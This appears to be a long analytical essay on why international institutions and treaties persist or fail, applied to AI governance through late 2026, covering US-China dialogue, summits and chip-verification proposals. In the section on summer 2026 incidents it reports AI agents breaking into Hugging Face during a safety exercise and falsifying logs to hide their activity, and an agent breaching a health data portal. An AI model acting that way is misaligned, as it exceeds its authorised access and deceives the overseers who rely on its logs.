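Keohane wrote *After Hegemony* to explain why agreements can last even when the leading state behind them weakens or loses interest. By the early 1980s the American share of the world economy was far below its postwar peak, yet most of the economic institutions the United States had helped to found were still working.

His explanation is that institutions make it easier to get information and to bargain. Ten governments need 45 separate agreements to settle a question in pairs, but only one in a standing body. Members report regularly on their actions, so each learns more about the others than it could alone. When a new problem arises, they already have a meeting place, voting rules and people who know each other.

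Governments will therefore keep institutions that they would not create. Suppose an institution takes 40 units of effort to negotiate and then gives its members a net benefit worth 3 units a year. Over ten years the benefit is 30, less than the 40 needed to negotiate it, so governments would not create it for that period. But once it exists, the 40 cannot be recovered, and closing it would lose them 30 over the next ten years.

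The American political scientist John Mearsheimer gave a realist reply in *The False Promise of International Institutions* (1994/95). He argued that powerful states create institutions to suit themselves, and that these institutions have hardly any effect of their own. In his view, NATO kept the peace in Western Europe because American power stood behind it. Like Grieco, he objected that Keohane neglected relative gains. By his reasoning, institutions should last only as long as the balance of power that produced them.

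Keohane and Mearsheimer can both cite NATO as evidence. The Soviet Union, its main enemy, collapsed in 1991, and the alliance has since doubled from 16 members to 32, which seems to support Keohane. But the United States remained by far its strongest member and wanted to keep it, so Mearsheimer can argue that power still explains its survival. The rival Warsaw Pact also fits his view, since it dissolved within two years of the Soviet Union losing control over Eastern Europe. Testing the two theories against each other would require studying many institutions whose founders had lost power or interest.

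### What keeps members in

Some flexibility helps a treaty survive crises. Suppose a state gains 10 from staying in a treaty, and loses 3 by obeying it in a normal year but 12 in a crisis. Without an exception, the state will leave when a crisis comes. If it can suspend its obligations for a year by paying its partners 4, it will do so in a crisis and stay in the treaty. In a normal year it will obey, because 3 is less than 4. If the payment were only 2, the state would use the exception every year and never obey the treaty. World trade rules have long included such an exception, which lets a country temporarily protect an industry that imports are seriously harming.

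An agreement's withdrawal terms determine how quickly a government can leave. The United States must give a year's notice before leaving the WHO. Donald Trump gave notice in July 2020, but Joe Biden won the election that November and cancelled the withdrawal on his first day in office. When Trump gave notice again in January 2025, no presidential election was due within the year. A notice period also gives other members time to prepare, though the Non-Proliferation Treaty's three months is short for that. However, making exit harder discourages some governments from joining.

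Permanent staff remember what members agreed and prepare the next step while ministers are busy. *The WHO FCTC's lessons for addressing the commercial determinants of health* describes how the tobacco convention's members, who have a governing body and a secretariat, were able to add a protocol on smuggling in 2012, which took effect in 2018. Staff also want to keep their jobs, so they may look for new tasks once the old one is finished, which keeps organisations running, including some that no longer do much good.

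Domestic groups that profit from an agreement will defend it. In 2017 Trump came close to leaving the North American Free Trade Agreement. American farmers and carmakers who sold to Mexico and Canada lobbied hard against leaving, and he renegotiated the agreement instead. Agreements that control a risk usually lack such defenders. People who avoided a disease because a distant laboratory was careful don't know that they benefited, so they won't lobby for the agreement.

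### How often organisations die

The political scientist Mette Eilstrup-Sangiovanni traced 561 international organisations that states founded between 1815 and 2005, and found that 218 of them, or 39 percent, no longer existed by 2015. All 561 had at least three member states, a secretariat or headquarters, and regular meetings. The 218 had lasted 23 years on average, and about half of them ended within twenty years of their founding. Scholars used to assume that such organisations almost never end.

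Cooperation often continued after an organisation ended. In 101 cases the organisation merged with another or a successor replaced it, as the United Nations replaced the League of Nations. Only about a fifth of the 561 organisations ended with nothing to replace them.

Mearsheimer would expect organisations to die when the balance of power shifts, and they often did. A quarter of those in existence died in the 1930s and 29 percent in the 1940s, compared with 5 percent in the 1980s. The figure rose to 18 percent in the 1990s, after the Cold War ended. *What Kills International Organizations?*, a later article, again found outside shocks to be a leading cause of death.

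Of the 47 organisations that existed in 1914, 31 survived the First World War and its aftermath. One was the telegraph union of 1865, now the ITU. The survivors had twice as many members on average as the others, and many had technical tasks. Across the two centuries, 28 percent of organisations with a worldwide membership died, compared with 41 percent of regional ones. Size may partly be a result of success, since states join organisations that work and leave those that don't.

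How long an organisation lasts also depends on its task. Technical and scientific organisations were the most durable, and when they ended, others usually took over their work. Security organisations were the most likely to disappear without a successor. Bodies that control dangerous technologies partly fit both categories, because their inspectors do technical work on matters that governments consider vital to their security.

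The evidence only partly supports each theory. Institutions die more often than Keohane's argument suggests, but too many survive wars and changes of leadership for them to merely reflect power. Large and important institutions survive more often than average. *The Death of Major International Organizations* identifies only 21 deaths among them since 1815.

*When is Withdrawal from International Organizations Deadly?* finds that an organisation is less likely to survive when a larger share of its members leaves. It tends to survive the departure of the dominant state in its region, and that state often returns after reforms. The data end in 2014, so they cannot show whether this would hold if the United States stayed away from dozens of worldwide bodies at once.

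An organisation can also survive while doing little or nothing. The political scientist Julia Gray found that only about half of international economic organisations were functioning. Others, which she called zombies, met now and then or existed only on paper.

### Whether treaties change anything

*International treaties have mostly failed to produce their intended effects* (Hoffman, Baral and colleagues, 2022) is the broadest attempt to measure what treaties achieve. The researchers searched 24,096 records, found 224 studies that measured the effects of treaties, and combined the results of the 82 of higher quality. Treaties on trade and finance consistently had their intended effects, but those on the environment, human rights, humanitarian crises, the sea and security had no measurable effect on average.

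Some treaties seemed to do harm. In *Most Existing International Treaties Do Not Work*, a summary for policymakers, Poirier and Hoffman report that the Convention on the Rights of the Child had the worst results and was associated with more child labour. They suggest that repressive governments sign such treaties for the diplomatic credit and face few consequences for breaking them. The General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade, which has no chapter on children, was associated with less child labour.

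The contrast between trade agreements and other agreements fits the earlier argument that states must take part in trade to benefit from it. A treaty on pollution or weapons has to create an incentive for states to take part.

Poirier and Hoffman found that enforcement, through measures such as financial sanctions and expulsion, was the only design feature associated with better results in treaties outside trade and finance. Complaint, oversight and transparency procedures made no measurable difference. In Democracy Without Borders' *Most existing international treaties do not work, study concludes*, Hoffman concludes that a treaty outside trade and finance is unlikely to be worth the effort without enforcement, and he applies this to the pandemic talks.

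That advice goes further than the evidence. Governments probably write penalties into treaties that they already intend to keep, so the penalties may be a sign of commitment rather than its cause. The finding also depends on what counts as enforcement. The plan for the synthesis, published as *International law's effects on health and its social determinants*, listed "naming and shaming" next to fines and legal penalties. If shaming counts as enforcement, enforcement is hard to separate from transparency. The finding that transparency made no difference is also hard to reconcile with the nuclear and chemical treaties, where inspections gave other states the facts on which to base pressure.

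The way the researchers combined the studies may also favour trade. To compare outcomes as different as child labour and tariffs, they converted every result into a Z-statistic, which is the estimated effect divided by its standard error. It measures how sure one can be that an effect exists, not how large it is. Suppose a trade treaty raises trade by 1 percent, with a standard error of 0.2, and a safety treaty cuts deaths by 30 percent, with a standard error of 20. The trade treaty has a Z of 5 and the safety treaty a Z of 1.5, so the trade treaty looks far more effective. Trade estimates are unusually precise because economists have figures for thousands of pairs of countries.

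Even for trade, the results vary. In 2004 the economist Andrew Rose found that membership of the WTO or its predecessor had little or no effect on a country's trade. *Does the WTO promote trade?* has since gathered 2,547 estimates from 71 papers. On average they show a positive effect, but its size depends strongly on how each study was done.

States also choose which treaties to join, and most of the underlying studies have to allow for that. Beth Simmons had found that countries which promised the International Monetary Fund not to restrict certain payments mostly kept their word. Jana von Stein objected in 2005 that the countries most likely to keep the promise were the ones that made it. Simmons and a co-author answered in *The Constraining Power of International Treaties* (2005) that a treaty can both screen its members and constrain them. The bias can also run the other way, making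 a useful treaty look useless or harmful, if the governments with the worst problems are the keenest to sign.

Hoffman and colleagues found that treaties had larger effects when studies measured from signing than from ratification, and no effect when studies measured from entry into force. They think negotiating and signing change behaviour by changing what governments regard as normal. Alternatively, governments and companies may adapt as soon as they expect a rule, as the makers of CFCs did. In that case the legal obligation still matters, even though behaviour doesn't change when it takes effect.

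For the gravest technology risks, studies of this kind can detect very little. Suppose a treaty halved the yearly chance of a nuclear attack from 1 percent to 0.5 percent. The chance of getting through fifty years without an attack would rise from about 61 percent to 78 percent. That would be an enormous benefit, but fifty years without an attack would be quite likely with or without the treaty, so no statistical test could show from that record whether the treaty had reduced the risk.

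## Cooperation on AI up to December 2026

AI has nothing like the treaties on nuclear weapons or the ozone layer. The first binding AI treaty, which the Council of Europe opened for signature in September 2024, covers human rights and democracy but excludes national security. Governments have also issued declarations, appointed expert panels and set up institutes to test models. In September 2026 the United States and China agreed to set up a channel to communicate about AI incidents. Some of these measures spread as governments copied each other, and a scare sped up others, but diplomats built most of them deliberately.

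### Rules that spread by copying

Several countries identify the most powerful AI models by the number of arithmetic operations used to train them, though no conference agreed on this measure. According to *The U.S. And China Agree On Almost Nothing Except AI’s Deadliest Risks* (2026), an opinion article republished by the Geneva Centre for Security Policy, South Korea uses about 10²⁶ operations as a reference point. A Chinese standards framework has a special tier near the same figure, and a draft bill in the US Congress would set a comparable threshold. Many governments also want developers to test for dangerous abilities before release and to report serious incidents.

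GCSP sees this as a sign that the major powers are starting to agree on four dangers: cyberattacks, help with biological and chemical weapons, mass manipulation, and systems that escape control. But an American executive order, which Trump later revoked, had already used the figure of 10²⁶ in October 2023, so other governments may simply have copied the number. Copying it is easy because each law binds only companies that operate in its own market.

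Exchange also spreads the dangers of AI. Chinese companies publish many of their models for anyone to download, and the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, blames Chinese models for AI-based cyberattacks. Bessent has an interest in saying so, but anyone can misuse a published model, and its maker cannot recall it.

### Summits, institutes and panels

Four summits between 2023 and 2026 produced joint texts, none of them binding.

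| Summit | Countries that signed | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Bletchley Park, November 2023** | 28, and the European Union | Yes | Yes |
| **Seoul, May 2024** (ministers' statement) | 27, and the European Union | Yes | No |
| **Paris, February 2025** | About 60 | No | Yes |
| **New Delhi, February 2026** | More than 80 | Yes | Yes |

More countries signed the AI summit declarations as the commitments in them became weaker. The Bletchley signatories warned that AI could do "serious, even catastrophic, harm". In Seoul, ministers said they would work towards shared thresholds for severe risks in time for the Paris summit, but the Paris statement included no such thresholds. The New Delhi declaration is mostly about access to AI and its economic benefits.

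Bletchley led to more lasting work. Britain and the United States created institutes to test frontier models, and by November 2024 a network of such institutes had ten members, including Japan, Kenya and the European Union. The members test the same models and compare results, which shows how much a finding depends on the method. China is not a member. Britain and the United States have since removed "safety" from their institutes' names.

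The Bletchley governments also commissioned the International AI Safety Report, which the Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio chairs. More than a hundred experts contributed to the second edition, published in February 2026. They summarise the evidence and recommend no policies. The ozone treaty's panels do similar work, but they report to the treaty's members, who can vote to tighten its limits, whereas no body with that power receives Bengio's report.

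In August 2025 the UN General Assembly created a scientific panel of forty experts and an annual Global Dialogue on AI Governance, both restricted to non-military AI. When the Assembly voted on the panel's members in February 2026, 117 states were in favour and only the United States and Paraguay were against. The British think tank Chatham House doubts that the UN can do much on AI, because it generally cannot override sovereign states and its practice of seeking consensus tends to weaken its texts.

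China wants the UN to be at the centre of AI governance. It has also been building its own group of partner countries. Asia Times (2026) reports that China formed AI partnerships with 28 nations, mostly from the Global South, at a conference in Shanghai in July 2026.

### Washington and Beijing

American and Chinese officials held their first formal talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024. The Americans complained about China's misuse of AI, and the Chinese complained about restrictions on chips. No second round followed. That November, in Lima, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that humans should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. Both governments included this agreement in their written accounts of the meeting.

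Donald Trump and Xi discussed AI in Beijing in May 2026. The following week, China's foreign ministry confirmed that they had agreed on a government dialogue about it, according to the South China Morning Post (2026). Bessent spoke of a protocol to keep the most advanced models away from terrorists. Liu (2026), of the Council on Foreign Relations, compared the two governments' accounts of the summit and found that both claimed stability but meant different things by it.

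After Xi's visit to Washington in September, the United States and China published nearly identical terms on AI. The American column follows the fact sheet quoted in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026), and the Chinese column follows *China and the United States Reach Eight Deliverables and Understandings* (China's Foreign Ministry, 2026).

| | White House | China's foreign ministry |
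|---|---|---|
| **Name** | Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue | AI Dialogue |
| **Purpose** | To exchange views on risks and benefits | The same |
| **Next exchange** | By November 2026 | In November 2026 |
| **Channel** | For "SI incidents" | For AI incidents |
| **Definition of an incident** | None | None |

"Super intelligence" is the Trump administration's name for AI in general. The White House said both leaders had agreed to use it, but the Chinese ministry said only that it respected the American wording, according to Mint's *US-China AI hotline*.

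The governments differ more over what the dialogue should lead to. Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, wrote that it "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance* reports that a Chinese spokesman called it an important pathway to AI that benefits everyone and said in the same answer that the UN should have a central role. The two governments can put off this disagreement as long as they only talk, but it would matter as soon as anyone proposed a rule for other countries.

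The channel resembles the hotline of 1963, but the governments that used the hotline controlled their own missiles and knew when they had launched one. Companies run most frontier AI, and a government cannot warn its rival about something its companies have kept from it. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA, the US government's international broadcaster, that both countries would first have to make big AI companies report serious incidents at home. They would then need to agree on a threshold for warning each other, and probably to assign technical staff.

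A warning can also give away secrets. If a government reports that an experimental system has broken into a foreign network, its rival learns roughly what the system can do. Triolo thinks the channel's survival in tense periods will depend on how well it protects sensitive information. Coe and Vaynman found the same trade-off in weapons inspections.

### The week of the Shenzhen meeting

In a speech in New York on 10 November, Bessent set out American hopes for the dialogue. He expected the United States and China to share methods for testing advanced models before release and for "keeping human judgment firmly in command", according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He also warned against illusions about how far their interests differ.

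Trump and Xi met for about an hour in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day Bessent told CNBC that they had agreed that people should always take part in any military decision AI makes, and that AI should not be autonomous in "major military actions". Neither government put this in a written statement after the talks, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. China's state news agency, Xinhua, gave a vaguer account, in which Xi told Trump that the two countries should prevent security risks and keep AI under human control (quoted in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations*, 2026).

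Bessent's two phrases also set different rules. A drone that picks and attacks a single truck without human involvement would break a rule that people must take part in any military decision, but a rule about major actions might allow it. Udinmwen (2026) notes in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither side has explained how the understanding would work. Checking compliance would be harder still, because a satellite cannot show whether an officer or a program approved a strike.

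The Shenzhen understanding is broader than the Lima one, which covered only nuclear weapons, but less firm because it rests on one official's account. The United States is expanding its use of autonomous weapons. In September its Secretary of War, Pete Hegseth, announced plans for an Autonomous Warfare Command, according to Frudd (2026), in *Bessent*.

On 16 November, three days before the meeting, the US Commerce Department tightened limits on China's access to advanced AI chips. The measures also cover data centres abroad where Chinese customers rent computing power, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. In his speech at the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen, Trump said the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of AI, though he also called for care over its "bad elements". After the summit, he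 said that he and Xi both wanted moderate safety regulations and would work on them together.

These positions are compatible if Trump accepts deals with China but rejects worldwide bodies. Bessent likewise argued that a rule on military decisions is separate from the competition. During the Cold War, the superpowers negotiated limits on their missiles while competing in most other fields. But when a country tightens its controls days before a meeting, its rival has reason to suspect that safety talks are another way to hold it back.

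Trump and Xi may meet again at the G20 summit in Miami on 14 and 15 December. Trump told Fox News that Xi would come, according to Argumenty i Fakty's *Трамп заявил, что Си Цзиньпин посетит саммит G20 в Майами* (2026). The United States, which is hosting the summit, planned to ask the other members not to create any oversight bodies, according to Stan's *The US will ask the G20 not to build anything* (2026). The summit is therefore unlikely to produce new AI institutions.

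### The incidents of summer 2026

In July 2026 nearly 700 agents built with OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. An agent is an AI system that carries out long tasks by itself, using tools such as a web browser. The agents broke in during a safety exercise and tried to hide their activity by falsifying logs, according to a Reuters report cited by VOA. Australia later said that an OpenAI agent had breached a government health data portal.

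Trump and Xi had agreed on a dialogue two months before these incidents. Wright attributes the talks to the announcement of Mythos in April, which fits the dates better than attributing them to the incidents.

The incident channel is more plausibly a result of the summer's incidents. The two governments agreed on it in September, after the Americans proposed an alert system for AI incidents that threaten national security. Triolo thinks an AI agent breaking into another country's networks is a likely reason to use it. Still, officials had been preparing AI talks since May and might have proposed a channel anyway. Drafts from before July would be the best evidence. If they already contained a channel, the incidents probably only sped up the agreement.

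An agreement on warnings has come before any agreement on safety, as it did after Chernobyl. The two governments have agreed to talk about incidents but have not agreed on any limits to what their companies may build. Chatham House expects durable governance of AI to come only after a crisis that makes inaction clearly worse than coordination. If so, the summer's incidents were probably too mild to bring this about, since they are not known to have killed anyone.

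### What the companies promised

Sixteen companies, including China's Zhipu AI, promised at the Seoul summit in 2024 to say what level of risk would be intolerable. They also promised that, in extreme cases, they would not develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risk below that level. Each company sets its own level and judges whether its models have reached it.

Anthropic, the American company that makes Mythos, had gone further by promising to pause if its safeguards were inadequate, but it dropped that pledge in February 2026. Semafor, a news site, reported that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. A developer in this position would rather be careful unless it expects rivals to overtake it.

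The incidents changed what some companies did. In August OpenAI announced a two-week halt to part of the training of its latest models. In late September the Associated Press reported that OpenAI was pausing training of its most capable models until it was confident in its additional safeguards. These halts delayed OpenAI's work whatever its competitors did, so they are better evidence of restraint than a declaration. But OpenAI had also suffered the most embarrassing incidents, and it alone decides when it has done enough to resume training.

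In September Dario Amodei, who heads Anthropic, published *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He called for outside evaluators inside AI companies, industry coordination on the speed of development, and cooperation between countries. Anthropic committed only to the evaluators. Sam Altman agreed about pacing and promised that OpenAI would match the commitment on evaluators. Elon Musk, who runs xAI, endorsed the call but made no comparable pledge. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta suggested that an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary, though Meta had delayed one of its models over safety concerns.

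Neither Amodei nor Altman bound his company to a speed limit. That at least partly answers Grace's question about what would stop the leading developers from pausing together, since they do not all want to. Some may also fear that an agreement among competitors to slow down would break antitrust law unless the government approved it. Evaluators inside the companies could still make a later agreement easier, because outsiders would already be able to see whether a company was keeping it.

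At the end of September six technology companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, signed an accord with Trump. It calls for internal controls and outside auditors, but *Superintelligence Accord* (Silva, 2026) describes it as a one-page voluntary pledge. Warnings from inside the industry have continued. In an essay on 22 November, Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, wrote that he found it hard to imagine people keeping control of machines a thousand times smarter than they are, but he made no commitments on Meta's behalf.

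### Measured against earlier agreements

The ozone treaty and the arms control agreements depended on a few conditions that AI meets only in part.

| Condition | What exists | What people propose | What is missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A known threshold** | Oversight of models above about 10²⁶ operations | Shared tests for dangerous abilities | Agreement on where the danger begins |
| **Verification** | Voluntary testing within countries | Registers of chips, inspection of data centres | Any right for one rival to check the other |
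| **Rewards and penalties** | American limits on chip sales | Access to chips in return for safeguards | Anything China gains by being careful |
| **Few key actors** | Two leading countries and a handful of companies | Talks among those few | Control over models anyone can download |
| **Room to amend** | A dialogue between Washington and Beijing | Regular review of thresholds | A text with limits to amend |

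Officials use the threshold of 10²⁶ operations to decide which models to examine, but nobody claims that a model becomes dangerous at that point. Governments and developers know even less about where the danger begins than did the players whose cooperation collapsed in the Magdeburg experiments.

Governments can arrange testing more easily at home than with rivals. In June, Trump ordered agencies to design a voluntary scheme that would give the government access to a frontier model for up to 30 days before its release. Chatham House argues that the United States has no incentive to restrain its industry by international agreement when it can regulate at home. But the United States still has something to gain from an agreement, because American law does not govern the Chinese models Bessent complains about.

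The United States has limited China's access to advanced AI chips since October 2022. American companies design most of these chips, which gives the United States the kind of leverage Farrell and Newman described. The controls may slow China's AI development, but China cannot get more chips by making its AI safer, whereas a country could escape the ozone treaty's trade ban by keeping to that treaty's limits.

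The United States could offer China chips in exchange for inspections. Critics would reply that the chips might strengthen China's armed forces, which is Grieco's problem of relative gains. The offer may also be losing its value. Nvidia's H200 is the most advanced chip China can buy under licence, but Bessent says China has ordered few because it is trying to build its own. He thinks China is many years behind. If he is right, there is still time for such a bargain, but China will need American chips less with each of its own factories that succeeds.

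### Counting chips

Training a frontier model takes a large amount of specialised hardware, which inspectors can count. A widely used Nvidia chip, the H100, can do about 10¹⁵ operations a second, though in practice a developer might get 40 percent of that. At this rate, a training run of 10²⁶ operations would occupy about 32,000 chips for 90 days. The chips and their cooling would draw roughly 45 megawatts, as much as tens of thousands of homes.

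Satellites can find a building that uses this much power, but they cannot show whether its computers are training a model or streaming films. Researchers have proposed tracking advanced chips instead. Few companies can make these chips, so the manufacturers could record each one and its buyer in a register. Inspectors would then visit data centres and check a random sample. If 5 percent of the registered chips were missing, a sample of 59 would have a 95 percent chance of including at least one of them. If one in a thousand were missing, inspectors would have to check about 3,000 for the same chance.

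Timing a chip's replies to a trusted server could also help prove where the chip is. A signal in an optical fibre travels about 200 kilometres in a millisecond. If the chip replies within 10 milliseconds, the signal has spent at most 5 each way, so the chip is no more than 1,000 kilometres from the server. A chip that replies this quickly to a server in Singapore cannot be in Shenzhen, some 2,600 kilometres away.

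Yonadav Shavit proposed in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023) a way for inspectors to check what the chips are doing. The chips would occasionally store a fingerprint of the model they are training, which is a short number that changes if anything in the model changes but does not reveal the model. The developer would later give inspectors a record of the training, and the inspectors would repeat a small part of the training. If the result matches the stored fingerprint, the record is probably accurate for that part. If the developer has secretly trained a second model, the chips will hold fingerprints that don't match any record the developer provided.

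Inspectors who repeat part of the training need access to the model, which may be worth billions and have military uses. Chatham House states that China cannot accept outside access to confidential models and training methods. A sealed computing centre that both sides have inspected could perform the check instead and report only whether the records match. It would work like the covers over Russian and American warheads, but engineers would have to convince both governments that no other information leaks out.

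China also has reason to distrust American chips that report their location, because a rival intelligence service could use the tracking function if it learned to control it. In July 2025 China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia over alleged security risks in a chip made for the Chinese market. Nvidia denied that its chips had back doors and opposed adding a way to disable them remotely.

A register would also miss smuggled chips and any that a country makes in secret. Better training methods make these gaps more serious. Ho and colleagues estimated in *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) that the computing power needed for a given performance halves roughly every eight months. After four years at that rate, training that once took 32,000 chips would take only 500. A thief who copies a dangerous model can also run it on much less hardware than its training required.

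Chip monitoring could show for a few years whether a large developer was keeping a promise not to train bigger models. It would be much less useful for detecting whether a smaller group was doing something dangerous with an existing model.

### Where the nuclear comparison fails

AI somewhat resembles nuclear technology because both rely on scarce materials, large plants and few suppliers. Mauricio Baker compared the two in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) and was cautiously optimistic about checking compliance with an AI treaty. He found that if governments prepared early, they could reduce the foreseeable problems to a level that nuclear inspectors had managed.

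The comparison with nuclear weapons is weakest where AI behaves like information. Physics keeps the amount of plutonium needed for a bomb roughly constant, but the computing power needed for a given AI ability keeps falling. AI models, unlike plutonium, can also be sent over the internet. Governments built nuclear weapons themselves, while private companies build most AI and sell it to hospitals, banks and armies. A government that gave up nuclear weapons could keep its nuclear power stations, but one that gave up frontier AI might lose much of the economic benefit too.

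AI is closer to biotechnology on the two tests that Vaynman and Volpe apply. Inspectors would find it hard to tell military from civilian AI work, and both the armed forces and industry use the technology widely. The Soviet Union's secret biological weapons programme shows that a state can secretly break a ban under such conditions.

Rivals can still work together on subjects that reveal little sensitive information. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall et al., 2025) examines whether joint research in each field could advance dangerous abilities, reveal sensitive information or give a partner an opportunity to do harm. It judges verification methods and shared protocols to be suitable. Joint work on verification also lets each side look for weaknesses in a device before having to rely on it.

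### Months of progress and years of negotiation

METR, an American research group, measures AI progress by the length of task a model can complete half the time, based on how long a skilled person would need. For a leading model of early 2025, this length was about an hour. For an early version of Mythos, tested in March 2026, it was at least 16 hours. METR considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable because its test tasks are too short. The length doubled about every seven months between 2019 and 2025. In May 2026 the UK AI Security Institute estimated a doubling time of about four months, using a stricter measure that requires 80 percent success.

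The table shows how much longer the tasks would become during negotiations of different lengths if either rate continued.

| Earlier negotiation | Months | Growth if doubling takes 7 months | Growth if it takes 4 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Nuclear accident convention, after Chernobyl** | 5 | 1.6 times | 2.4 times |
| **Test ban treaty, after the Cuban crisis** | 9 | 2.4 times | 4.8 times |
| **Pandemic Agreement, from the decision to negotiate** | 41 | 58 times | About 1,200 times |

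Starting from 16 hours, the last figure would mean tasks that take a person almost ten working years. No one knows whether the trend will last that long, and task length does not directly measure danger. METR mostly tests software work with clear results, which is easier for AI than many jobs. But even at the slower rate, negotiators who took as long as those on the Pandemic Agreement would end up writing rules for systems very different from those that existed when they began.

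People who think norms for AI cannot be left to grow slowly can cite nuclear weapons. The restraint that Tannenwald describes strengthened over decades, while the weapons stayed recognisably the same and only a few states had them. There may not be decades to develop norms for AI. If developers will have systems they cannot control by 2030, a norm that matures in 2050 will be too late, however many states eventually accept it.

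Norms can also form quickly, though, as the biologists' pause on DNA experiments shows. In two years Washington and Beijing have gone from a sentence about nuclear weapons to an understanding, at least as Bessent describes it, about military decisions in general. But colleagues could damage the careers of biologists who broke the pause, and neither government faces a similar threat if it ignores the Shenzhen understanding.

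GCSP argues that quick, narrow agreements are enough at first, because cooperation on civil aviation, nuclear safety and disease surveillance all started with practical steps and grew. Several specialists who spoke to VOA have similarly modest hopes. Sam Bresnick of Georgetown University would have the countries start by discussing how each sees the risks, and Melanie Sisson of the Brookings Institution thinks even a modest agreement could be a foundation for later ones. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, suspects that the September results are close to the most the two countries can achieve together.

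A limited agreement can be enough to address a specific danger. For example, a working communication channel between two governments might keep one from mistaking an escaped AI agent for an attack by the other. It could start as soon as both governments have staff for it and a shared definition of an incident. The channel would not address the danger from a developer that takes risks because it fears falling behind competitors. The two countries would need limits and a way to verify them, which took the longest to establish in past agreements.

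Fearon's argument about bargaining implies that states should agree sooner on a one-year limit on AI than on a permanent one, and negotiators could adjust the limit to new models each time they renewed it. But inspections take time to set up, and few governments would open their data centres under an agreement that might expire before inspectors had learned to use their equipment. States could begin joint research on verification before they agree on any limit, which would reduce the time needed to set up inspections later.
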